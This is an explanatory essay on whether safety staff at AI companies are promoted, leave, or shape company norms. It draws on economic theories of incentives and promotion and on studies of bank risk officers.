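# Safety staff and senior leadership at AI companies: who is promoted, who leaves and who sets the norms

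## Safety work and promotion in AI companies

Safety staff at an AI company are the employees whose main task is to find, measure or reduce harms from AI systems, whatever their job title. They are far outnumbered by colleagues who train models and build and sell products. People inside and outside the industry disagree about how far safety staff rise. Some argue that they are promoted more slowly than employees who build things, or leave sooner, so few reach the positions where people decide how the company works. Others argue that safety expertise is rare, that companies compete for it, and that it has already helped people reach top positions.

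### Who does what

The best-known developers of general-purpose AI include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Meta. Some have grown very fast. *Reflections on OpenAI*, by an engineer who left the company in mid-2025, reports that OpenAI went from a little over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 in about a year. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) put Anthropic's workforce at more than 2,500.

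Research teams design and train the models. Product teams turn them into chatbots, coding tools and services for other firms, and sales teams, often called "go-to-market", find customers. Safety teams test models for harmful behaviour and build safeguards. Policy teams deal with governments and help write the rules for how people may use the models.

The mix of jobs that AI companies advertise varies. In *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's count of job advertisements, research made up 36% of Google DeepMind's open posts and go-to-market roles only 6%, since Google handles most of the selling. Go-to-market roles made up about 40% of open posts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fore counted more than 500 open posts at Anthropic in August 2026, including about 90 in sales, over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. These figures do not separate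 safety research from other research.

Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes models more able or products more useful, such as training a larger model on more data. A typical safety task is to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous replies to users who mention self-harm, and then to reduce that rate. Foresight work is safety work on harms that have not yet happened, such as testing before release whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Large technology companies also have "responsible AI" teams, which work on fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI.

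Some work contributes to both safety and AI capabilities. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Researchers widely regard this as a safety technique because it makes models easier to control, but it has arguably also sped up the whole field. An engineer who works on it can show a manager a better product, while a colleague who spends the same months testing a model for weapons risks may have only a report that the model is not dangerous.

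It is hard to tell from outside how much of the safety work at these companies is foresight work. The former OpenAI engineer wrote that a large number of people there worked on safety, more than readers of the company's critics might guess. Most of the effort he saw went to what he called practical risks, such as hate speech, abuse, self-harm and bio-weapons, and less went to theoretical ones, such as AI systems that seek power. His view was limited because he worked on a product team, and OpenAI left most of this work unpublished. His categories also differ from the ones used here, since he counted bio-weapons as a practical risk, while testing whether AI systems help with them is foresight work.

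### Levels, titles and pay

Large technology companies rank their engineers by numbered levels. Google's run from L3 to L10, Facebook's from E3 to E9 and Microsoft's from 59 to 80, according to *3.3 Career progression*, a guide to jobs in machine learning. Higher levels tend to bring more pay, responsibility and decision-making power. Many companies have separate career ladders for people who keep doing technical work and people who manage others, according to Holloway's *Setting Levels and Titles*. An engineer can therefore become quite senior without managing anyone.

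Typically, a manager nominates someone for promotion, and more senior staff compare that person's record with the written expectations for the next level. If those expectations focus on launching products, a safety researcher has less to show.

AI companies have kept some of the flatter structure of start-ups. According to Anthropic's *Join the team*, a careers page from mid-2025, research and engineering hires all share the title "member of technical staff". OpenAI adopted the same title because, its president, Greg Brockman, said in 2023, the company did not want to sort people into researchers and engineers. It is hard to judge a person's standing from the title. *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*, a Business Insider article reposted by 1001rss, describes a chief technology officer who gave up that post at the software company Workday to become a member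 of technical staff at Anthropic. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, also moved to a technical staff post after serving as Anthropic's chief product officer.

Employees who share a title are still ranked by level. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, quoted Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company assigns each new hire a level and does not negotiate it. Outsiders cannot see which level an employee holds.

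*Reflections on OpenAI* says that the company historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. Skill at presentations or office politics counted for less than it might elsewhere. This rule does not appear to favour any type of work, but the essay also says that researchers picked their own problems, so a problem seen as boring or already solved would probably attract nobody. Routine safety testing could suffer as a result, though the essay gives no example of this. It adds that OpenAI had begun to hire many senior leaders from outside, so promotion is only one way into a senior role.

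Part of the pay comes as equity, a stake in the company that employees usually earn in instalments over several years, which rewards them for staying. 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should, a situation known as "golden handcuffs". Competitors' offers can encourage people to leave. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta have given AI researchers large stock packages that they can sometimes turn into cash within months.

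Equity also gives safety staff a financial interest in the launches they are supposed to examine. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists equity as a staff benefit, with no exception for people who test models. The company's leaders appear to worry about the effect. As Anthropic prepared for a stock-market listing, its interviewers reportedly began asking candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Fore quotes one candidate from an anonymous forum who admitted answering that this would not make them happy.

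### Authority, influence and norms

Formal authority is the power that comes with a post, such as control over budgets, staffing, launches or company policy. Senior roles are the posts that carry it, from team head to vice president, executive or board member. A team's reporting line, the chain of managers above it, determines who can overrule the team.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes an unusual structure at the top of the company. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the choice of the remaining directors. Other employees will receive shares with voting rights only on limited matters. The commentator Mowshowitz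 (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees acting together can still overrule the trust.

Below senior leadership, many decisions start with the people who build the products. OpenAI's coding agent Codex grew out of three or four rival prototypes, and small groups at the company commonly began such projects without asking permission. The final product went from first lines of code to launch in seven weeks. The team had about eight engineers, about four researchers, two designers, two go-to-market staff and a product manager, so any safety specialists who tested the product presumably came from elsewhere in the company. The leading companies have each published a safety framework for the most capable models, which sets out which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards, and who decides.

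Informal influence is the ability to change a decision that belongs to someone else. A venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade argues in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that technical staff have a great deal of it. Very few people can extend what the best models do; one technologist told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Standout researchers receive $5 million or more a year, and losing them could be fatal to a company. Staff have used this influence to press for new oversight bodies and, once, to bring back a chief executive whom the board had fired. But the essay also notes that leaders control the budgets for training models, and that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone.

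In that argument, the scarce staff are the people who make models more capable. Safety staff share the influence that comes with scarcity only if they are just as hard to replace or if capabilities staff take up their cause.

People with formal authority also shape organisational norms, the shared expectations about how a company works, such as whether a launch waits for an unfinished test. In 2025, when Meta was trying to hire researchers from its competitors, reportedly with signing bonuses of $100 million, Amodei decided that Anthropic would not respond with individual raises. He said openly that someone Meta happened to pick did not deserve ten times the pay of an equally skilled colleague. Staff then knew what to expect if they brought in an outside offer. Amodei's position allowed him to refuse the raises and explain his decision to the whole company. He called the episode "a unifying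 moment for the company", though he was judging his own decision. Fortune (2026) reported that he takes an "unfiltered" approach when he discusses the company's direction with employees, and OpenAI's executives regularly join staff discussions on Slack.

An executive can set a norm about testing by delaying a launch until a safety test is complete and telling staff why, whereas a junior tester who thinks the launch should wait can only ask for a delay.

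### The claim and its rival

The claim that safety staff lack standing joins three statements, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

The first claim is that foresight work earns less credit towards promotion than capabilities work of similar quality. Theorists have offered several reasons why preventing a harm might go unrewarded. A fair test would have to compare people of similar skill and experience, because a young safety team will have had fewer promotions whatever its managers value.

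According to this argument, safety staff are underrepresented in senior roles because they don't get enough credit for their work. But there may be other reasons, such as some staff preferring research to management or leaving for better offers. A company could also undervalue safety work in its promotions and still have leaders who once did such work, if it hired them from outside or they founded the company.

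The remaining claim is that the absence of safety staff from senior roles changes a company's norms. This would be false if executives with a product background delayed risky launches just as often, perhaps from fear of lawsuits, or if safety researchers acted like other executives once they had the job. The second possibility is plausible. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that colleagues at an AI company can change a person's views in ways the person would not endorse.

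Departures can produce a similar result without changing anyone's views. If the safety staff who object most strongly resign, those who remain will be more comfortable with the company's direction. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's make-up caused by who joins, stays or rises. Hiring can have the same effect, and asking candidates about worthless stock is one way to attempt it.

One argument for the rival claim is that safety roles can be very hard to fill, according to 80,000 Hours, because they require technical skill, a thorough understanding of the risks and sometimes many years of experience. A reputation for safety may also help a company recruit. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted some top engineers. Anthropic is now one of the leading developers, and its founders and executives include safety researchers.

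These facts suggest that safety staff are not simply marginal, but they do not show whether safety staff get credit for their work. Scarcity raises what a company will pay to hire someone. Promotion comes later and depends on how others judge the work, so a company could offer a safety researcher high pay and never make that person a vice president. Founders reach senior positions without having to be promoted. The strongest evidence for the rival claim would be safety staff rising as fast as their peers in companies that other people founded.

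### What the evidence can show

Theory can explain why safety work might go uncredited and predict where, but it cannot establish how often this happens. Research on banks and other high-risk industries is more useful for understanding seniority and norms, because it can compare firms that gave their risk managers high rank with firms that did not. It is uncertain whether the results apply to AI companies.

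Interviews give the most direct evidence of what earns credit, because safety staff can describe what their managers praised and ignored. However, interviews cannot establish how common these experiences are, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. Researchers can use career records to count who holds senior roles, but not to explain why, and flat job titles hide much of the ranking below the executives. Job advertisements indicate where a company plans to grow. The research group Epoch AI used them to infer that OpenAI and DeepMind were betting on robotics, but advertisements do not show who will later be promoted.

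Reports on particular cases can show, better than any other evidence, how a person's decision led to a changed norm. But journalists mostly hear about conflicts, and a resignation can have many causes. *Reflections on OpenAI* attributes about 70% of leaders' departures from the company to growth, which had made their jobs very different within two or three years. Discussing a wave of exits from the start-up Thinking Machines, a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that they "have more to do with money than otherwise". Written policies show who is supposed to decide on a launch, but someone else may decide in practice.

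Company-wide retention rates are a poor measure of how many safety staff leave. Burleigh gives rates for employees hired over the previous two years: 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Safety staff are such a small part of each workforce that they could leave at twice the general rate without changing these figures much.

The best test of the statement about credit would be to compare promotion rates for safety and capabilities staff who started at the same level. No AI company appears to publish promotion rates by type of work, though some could probably calculate them. OpenAI, for example, advertised for a *People Research Scientist* to design studies and evaluate its processes for managing employees.

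## Theories of why prevention may earn little credit

Without promotion figures from AI companies, the claim that safety staff get too little credit rests largely on theory. The theories come from studies of car factories, sales contracts, contests between executives and badly run railways. They offer four explanations: successful prevention may be invisible, managers may be unable to measure it, promotion contests may favour people who take risks, and the employees who care most about safety may leave. A company with any one of these problems could end up with few safety staff at the top, and fixing one would not necessarily fix the others.

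### Failures that never happen

Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, from a remark by an engineer at a car company. They had spent a decade studying why programmes to improve how companies work so often fail, and had done more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors.

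In their model, output depends on how long people work and on the capability of the process they use, meaning how much good output each hour yields. Capability builds up when people spend time on maintenance, training and the causes of defects, and it wears away when they stop. The gains take a few months to arrive for a simple machine and can take several years for something as complex as product development.

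A manager who misses a target can press people to work harder or ask them to improve the process. Pressure raises output at once. When staff have no more hours to give, they start to skip maintenance and training, and output rises again because a machine rarely breaks on the day someone skips its service. Repenning and Sterman call this the Shortcuts loop. Months later the neglected process yields less, so the manager applies more pressure, and staff have even less time for improvement. They call this cycle the Reinvestment loop. It can also work in the other direction, when a better process frees time that staff can use to improve it further. In most of the companies they studied, the cycle made the process worse.

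Managers can easily misread the results of pressuring employees to work harder. Suppose a manager needs six more hours of productive work a week from each employee. Under pressure, employees find two hours by cutting breaks and four by cutting training and maintenance. The manager sees six extra hours and concludes that people had been slacking. Only the two hours from breaks are extra effort, so the manager overestimates the gain by a factor of three. Employees also hide problems from managers. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone there concealed known defects.

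The article also argues that companies that depend on emergency repairs reward the people who rescue late projects. Over time, these people fill the senior posts, and they tend to favour others like themselves. One project leader said, "Frankly, that's how I got where I've gotten." This part of the theory matters most for safety staff, but it has the thinnest support because it rests on interviews and not on a count of who was promoted.

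Even without pressure or concealment, an observer might miss good prevention because most years pass without an accident under careless managers too. Suppose a careless manager runs a 10% risk of an accident each year and a careful manager runs a 5% risk. A year without an accident then has a probability of 0.90 under the careless manager and 0.95 under the careful one, so it is only 1.06 times as likely under the careful manager. Each such year therefore multiplies the odds that the manager is careful by 1.06. It takes about 20 accident-free years to triple those odds, which would raise an observer's estimate that the manager is careful from 50% to about 75%.

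An accident is far more informative than a quiet year. It is twice as likely under the careless manager, so it halves the odds that the manager is careful and cancels the evidence from about 13 quiet years. A reputation for prevention therefore takes years to build, and one accident can undo it. This will often happen to careful managers, who have only a 36% chance of getting through 20 years without an accident.

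The calculation also assumes that the observer knows both rates, which nobody does in foresight work. There is no reliable figure for how often an untested model would help someone make a biological weapon, so a manager can learn very little about the testers from a year without such an attack.

Prevention can get credit where failures are common. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team led by the manager Winston Ledet built a game in which employees ran a simulated plant. Players who invested in planned maintenance saw costs rise before they fell. Real plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993 cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not.

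BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same methods in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had already seen this happen in the game and did not give up. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. BP also found a buyer for the refinery, which it had said it would close.

A plant with 640 failures a year has about 12 a week, so a real improvement shows within a month or two. A team that reduces a chatbot's dangerous replies to users who mention self-harm can likewise count those replies before and after its work, but a team that guards against a catastrophe with no precedent has no events to count. Du Pont's programme had measured success, yet company-wide cost cutting still limited its growth. Ledet took early retirement and went to work with other firms that wanted the game.

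If prevention earns little credit because its successes are invisible, people who prevent frequent failures should get more credit than people who prevent rare ones. The theory would be much less plausible if staff who work on unprecedented catastrophes were promoted as fast as equally skilled colleagues who work on everyday abuse and errors.

### Work that managers cannot measure

Even when a harm is common, it may be hard to tell how much any one employee did to prevent it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when it can measure only some of them. In their main example, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may work harder on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

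The same model fits an engineer at an AI company who builds product features, which the company can measure, and also looks for ways the product could cause harm, which it cannot. It uses these symbols:

- t₁ is the engineer's effort on features, and t₂ is the effort on looking for harms.
- B(t₁, t₂) is the value of this effort to the company. B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little more effort on features and on looking for harms.
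- C(t₁, t₂) is the personal cost to the engineer, such as tiredness. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how fast the cost of extra effort on each task rises as the engineer does more of it. C₁₂ shows how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other.
- s₁² is the variance of the random error in the company's measure of feature work.
- r is the engineer's aversion to risk.
- b₁ is the bonus for each unit of measured feature work, on top of a fixed wage.

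The engineer works on features until the bonus for doing more is no longer worth the extra effort. Looking for harms brings no bonus, so the engineer does only as much of it as interest or professional pride motivates. If the two tasks compete for the engineer's attention (C₁₂ is positive), a larger bonus for features draws effort away from looking for harms.

The company picks the bonus that gives the largest total benefit, after subtracting the engineer's effort cost and the cost of making the engineer's pay depend on an imperfect measure. That second cost is ½ · r · b₁² · s₁². The best bonus is

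b₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r · s₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of more feature work minus the value of the harm-finding it displaces. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of harm-finding lost for each extra unit of feature work. The denominator is larger when the measure is noisy or the engineer dislikes risk, which makes the bonus smaller.

Suppose B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and r · s₁² all equal 1. If the tasks do not compete, C₁₂ is 0 and the best bonus is 0.50. If C₁₂ is 0.5, each extra unit of feature work displaces half a unit of harm-finding, and the best bonus falls to 0.5/1.75 = 0.29. If harm-finding is also twice as valuable, so that B₂ is 2, the best bonus is zero.

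Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that when a job is worthless unless the worker does a task that nobody can measure, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They used this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A builder who hurried to earn the bonus might do careless work.

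In all these cases the employer knows which work it cannot measure and protects that work by lowering the reward for everything else. An AI company that followed the model would avoid rewarding launches too strongly. The complaint that safety staff get too little credit would be true only of a company that is less careful or cannot act on what it knows.

The model covers pay but not promotion, so the explanation also requires further assumptions. Managers would have to promote people largely on measured output, without discounting it for neglected work. Safety staff and product engineers would have to compete for the same posts, which they would not do if the company reserved some senior posts for safety. Finally, something would have to stop the company from correcting the bias, and competition for staff could do this. Rival companies can see a successful product but not a harm that someone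 quietly prevented. They may offer the product's builder a better job, so a company that withholds a promotion risks losing the engineer.

Separate safety teams are a partial remedy, and the theory supports them. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job, with stronger incentives, and the rest into another. A tester on a separate team does not have to give up a launch bonus to finish a test, but has no launches to show a promotion committee. Safety staff could end up with weaker rewards because the company designed its jobs sensibly, even if nobody there undervalues safety.

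Some evidence supports the theory as an account of pay. In the American electronics industry, the perceived difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent agents. Fast-food chains let franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of similar company-owned stores typically have no explicit bonus. Neither finding concerns promotion.

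An AI company could test this theory. Some safety work has become easier to measure, for example when a team builds a standard test that gives every new model a score. If managers start to rely on that score and the team's members are still promoted no faster, poor measurement was probably not what held them back.

### Promotion contests and risk

A company could measure everyone's results perfectly and still promote the wrong people, because good results can come from luck. Li's *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* describes a 2008 model by the economists Goel and Thakor in which several managers compete to replace a retiring chief executive. Some are overconfident, some judge risk correctly, and some are too timid. The overconfident managers underestimate their projects' risks, so they take bigger gambles than they realise. Most gambles do not succeed spectacularly, but the best result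 in the group is likely to come from one that did. A board that promotes the manager with the best result will therefore tend to choose someone overconfident, even if it only wants to maximise the company's value.

For example, suppose one careful candidate always scores 5, while three risk-takers each score 8 or 2 with equal odds, so all four average 5. The careful candidate wins only if all three risk-takers score 2, which happens one time in eight. In a fair draw, that candidate would win one time in four, so choosing the highest scorer halves their chances.

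The careful candidate's disadvantage grows with the number of competing risk-takers. A careful candidate facing one risk-taker wins half the time, which is no disadvantage, but one facing seven has a 1 in 128 chance, compared with 1 in 8 in a fair draw. The bias towards risk-takers should therefore be strongest at large, fast-growing companies with many ambitious candidates.

The outcome also depends on the rules of the contest. If the company runs it for three years and rules out anyone who has ever scored 2, each risk-taker has a one in eight chance of remaining eligible, and the careful candidate wins about two times in three. A careful candidate's chances depend on whether failures come to light before the promotion and whether the company holds people responsible for them. In AI development, a manager who rushes a launch might get the credit within weeks, while the harm could take years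 to appear or could happen at another company that copied the approach.

Researchers have tested the idea on chief executives. Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014), in *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, measured confidence with data on executives' stock options and found that overconfident senior executives were more likely to become chief executive. Li found that overconfident chief executives were disproportionately common in innovative industries. This fits the theory, but it may instead be that bold people seek out innovative industries and that boards there want them.

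Banerjee and colleagues found some evidence that firms choose overconfident executives deliberately. Mature, low-risk firms that might need a change of strategy tended to appoint them, and these firms gained in value and got more from their innovation. Promoting a risk-taker was apparently a good decision for them. The leading AI companies are neither mature nor low-risk, so the result does not easily apply to them.

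Working on safety is also different from being cautious. A safety researcher may spend years on a bold idea that will probably fail, and a product manager may be very careful. The theory applies to safety staff only if they make more cautious decisions than their colleagues or if other people assume that they do. It would be less plausible if AI companies promoted people with steady records as often as people whose results were equally good on average but varied more.

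### When the most worried leave

The remaining explanation involves no unfair promotion decisions. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation in decline. They can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change it (voice). The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts how he set out to explain why Nigeria's railways performed so badly when they had to compete with trucks. The businesses with the most cargo, and the most reason to complain, had quickly switched to trucks. The railways had lost the customers who would have pressed them to improve, and because the government subsidised the railways, managers did not much mind the lost revenue.

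Hirschman thought the same could happen to state schools. If the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, this may alarm the administrators, but the school loses its best critics. An AI company with far more applicants than vacancies may be in a similar position to the railways, because it can replace a safety researcher who resigns in protest, perhaps with someone who has fewer objections.

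Some dissatisfied people complain instead of leaving. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a model in which customers are more likely to complain when a few firms dominate a market, and tests it on tweets to major American airlines. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so by analogy their safety staff might be more inclined to stay and argue. But customers are not employees, and safety researchers can also move to universities, charities or government institutes.

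*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares such departures to a technique physicists use to cool a gas. The fastest atoms escape from a trap, which lowers the average energy of those that remain. Similarly, when sceptics leave a cult after a failed prophecy, the remaining members are more devout on average, even if nobody's beliefs have changed. Members who were only doubtful now look like extreme sceptics, and they may leave next.

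Yudkowsky's essay starts from the idea that cults often come back stronger after a prophecy fails. A reader's comment under the essay quotes a 2011 Slate article by Vaughan Bell, which reported that later studies of such groups found no burst of recruitment and that most groups made only minor adjustments to their beliefs. This weakens the essay's opening claim but not its arithmetic about departures, which does not depend on cults.

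A hypothetical company has 100 employees, 30 of whom are especially concerned about safety. Each year 30% of the safety-minded employees leave, compared with 15% of the others, and the company hires nobody. After three years, about 10 of the 30 remain, along with 43 of the other 70. The share of safety-minded staff has fallen from 30% to 19% without any bias in promotion.

Hiring slows this decline but does not prevent it. If the company replaces everyone who leaves and 30% of the newcomers are safety-minded, the share is 23% after three years and settles at about 18%. The effect is stronger among people with long service, who often fill senior posts. Of the original 100 employees, about 36 would still be there after five years, and only 14% of those would be safety-minded. Even if the company promoted its veterans at random, few of its leaders would be safety-minded.

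In a fast-growing company, hiring affects the average view of staff more than departures do. OpenAI roughly tripled in size in one year, after which most of its staff were new, so their views must have shaped the average far more than any resignations could. Departures can also make a company more cautious. Employees who find it too cautious may leave for a faster competitor, and safety staff who leave one company may concentrate in another.

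Career records can show, at least roughly, whether safety staff leave faster than similar colleagues. This explanation fails if they don't. If they do, the next step is to compare promotions among those who stay. Departures alone would explain the shortage if safety staff with five years' service reached senior posts as often as other employees who had been there as long. Even then, managers might be partly to blame, because some people may have left after seeing that they would not be promoted.

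### Safety work that helps products

Much of the safety work at AI companies, such as training with human feedback, also improves the product. It is therefore wrong to treat this work as a cost or a distraction from the main business, as all four theories do.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, C₁₂ is negative when effort on safety makes feature work easier. Rewarding feature work then encourages safety work too, instead of drawing effort away from it, so the best bonus for feature work is higher. With C₁₂ at −0.5 and the other numbers as before, it rises from 0.50 to 0.86. Safety staff whose work makes features easier to build should do well in an ordinary promotion system. Foresight work, such as testing for weapons risks, often doesn't help feature work, and a bad result may delay a launch.

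Companies' published research gives some idea of how much safety work falls on each side. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It also considers why a company would want each kind of research: to protect its reputation, comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

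| Area of research | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Understanding the inner workings of models | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% |
| Small models built to show deception or similar faults | 1% |
| Risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0% |

The largest category of research was the one that most clearly benefited products. Delaney and colleagues expected that, without outside funding, research on deliberately faulty models, interacting AI systems and systems that are safe by design would progress slowly, because companies had few reasons to do more of it.

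Some of the papers don't fit this pattern. Nearly a quarter were about how models work internally, which is less obviously useful in a product. Some of the papers on human feedback covered methods for supervising future systems, such as having two AI models debate in front of a human judge. These methods were too undeveloped to help the chatbots of the time. The count is also more than two years old and doesn't measure whom companies promoted. It leaves out unpublished work, and companies have a reason to keep commercially useful safety research to themselves, so the true share of product-related work may have been higher.

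Comparing promotions within safety teams would help test the theories about credit. If the theories are right, people who work on human feedback should rise faster than equally able people who test for future dangers. If both groups rise equally slowly, something else is holding safety staff back, such as a dislike of anyone who might object to a launch.

### Accidents, laws and scarce experts

How much managers value foresight work can change quickly after an accident. In the earlier example, people needed about 20 quiet years to recognise a careful manager because accidents were rare. If the yearly risks were 40% and 20% instead, four quiet years would be enough. An accident that convinces a company it is in serious danger should therefore make prevention easier to recognise as well as to fund.

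A serious incident creates work for the people who respond to emergencies. Repenning and Sterman would expect whoever fixed the problem under pressure to get the credit, rather than the colleague who had warned about it. One way to test this is to check which of the two got the next promotion after serious incidents at AI companies. If it was usually the person who gave the warning, the theory doesn't fit these companies well.

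Regulation can make foresight work valuable even when no accident occurs. When a law requires a test before release, the product team cannot launch without it, and a manager can see who delivered it. The tester can then cite a result for promotion that looks much more like a product. Companies' own safety frameworks can have the same effect if managers actually delay launches to meet them.

Required work can still have low status. One company that Repenning and Sterman studied appointed "compliance managers" whose only job was to make engineers follow a new development process. Many engineers in their study saw such processes as extra paperwork on top of an impossible workload and worked around them. A law could similarly create many safety jobs whose holders fill in forms and have no say over product launches. Banks have long had senior risk officers, and their experience provides some evidence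 on when such a post carries real authority.

Because safety experts are scarce, they may be able to bargain for a senior title, a larger team or a direct line to the chief executive, as well as money. Their complaints carry more weight because they might leave. Once they leave, though, they can no longer bargain, and the company may learn little if they do not explain why they resigned.

Safety staff have more bargaining power when other employers can see their work. A researcher who publishes well-known papers can show them to a competitor. Delaney and colleagues note that research into how models work is fairly safe to publish, whereas some research on attacks could help attackers. A specialist who spends three years on confidential weapons tests may therefore find it much harder than an equally skilled colleague with many publications to get the outside offer that would persuade a manager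 to promote them.

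## Evidence from banks and other high-risk industries

Risk managers at banks are in much the same position as safety staff at AI companies. They bring in no revenue, and their job may require them to stop highly paid traders from making profitable but dangerous bets. Listed banks publish details about their top executives, and their shares trade every day, so researchers can check whether banks that gave risk managers a high rank lost less money.

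### Rank, pay and losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Together these held 78% of the assets in the country's banking system at the end of 2007. From company filings for 1994 to 2009, Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of the strength of each bank's risk management. It has six parts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk across the whole company
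- whether the risk officer was an executive officer
- whether the risk officer was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether the board committee that oversees risk had an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

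The researchers combined the six parts into one number using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives the most weight to parts that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they did not have to decide which parts mattered most.

Most banks had a chief risk officer, but fewer than half gave the post high standing. Across all banks and years, 81% had one, 40% made that person an executive officer, and 21% had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives. The share of banks with a risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008.

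The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average was 4.7%. The study estimated an equation of this form:

tail risk this year = β × index last year + controls + bank effect + year effect

The controls include the bank's size, profits and bad loans. The bank effect accounts for a bank's permanent traits, such as a long-standing culture of caution, and the year effect accounts for shocks that hit every bank at once. The estimated β was negative, so stronger risk management went with lower tail risk. When the index was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between banks, tail risk was 5.4% lower in the model without the bank effect and 13.2% lower in the model with it. The average fall on a bad day would then be about 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%.

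Banks with a high index in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns, and a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with 10.6% lower tail risk. It is less clear what their risk managers had prevented. An initial finding that these banks held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis disappeared once the researchers allowed for the biggest banks' very large holdings.

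In ordinary years, banks with strong risk management were more profitable, but their shares did no better than those of other banks, so risk officers could not cite the share price as proof of good work until the crisis.

### Whom the risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at reporting lines, beginning with 372 US banks whose shares lost an average of 38% between July 2007 and December 2008. The chief risk officer sat on the executive board at 49 of these banks, but their shares did no better than those of the other banks.

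For 85 mostly larger banks, the researchers could also find out whom the risk officer reported to. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board of directors had share returns about 24 percentage points higher in the crisis than otherwise similar banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. Aebi and colleagues argue that chief executives want growth while risk officers want to limit the risks taken to get it, so a risk officer who reports to the chief executive may be overruled.

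These differences are very large, but they come from only seven banks where the risk officer reported to the board and six where the officer reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks could account for much of the result. The six also did worse than the remaining 72, which is odd because some of those may have had no chief risk officer. All six officers sat on the executive board, so if the result is right, their high rank did not help.

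Aebi and colleagues estimate that a bank with a board risk committee did better than a bank without one only if the committee met at least six or seven times a year. The average committee met about four times. Banks with more independent directors, or more directors with a background in finance, did no better in the crisis and in some tests did worse. The researchers suggest that boards had pushed their banks to make money for shareholders, which meant taking risks that later went wrong. Reporting to the board would therefore help a risk officer only if the board wanted to hear about risks.

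### Do strong risk officers make banks safer?

Cautious leaders might both avoid risky loans and appoint a powerful risk officer, so banks with powerful risk officers could take less risk even if the officers made no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli's equation includes a fixed effect for each bank, which controls for caution that stays constant but not for caution that grows after a bad year.

One of their tests supports this sceptical view. Many banks suffered heavy losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks strengthen their risk management when they discover a danger, the banks with the worst losses should have strengthened it most. The index rose at banks of all kinds after 1999, but it rose no faster at the banks with the worst losses, and from 1999 to 2009 those banks had weaker risk management than others of similar size. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is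 fairly fixed and affects both the risks it takes and the standing of its risk managers.

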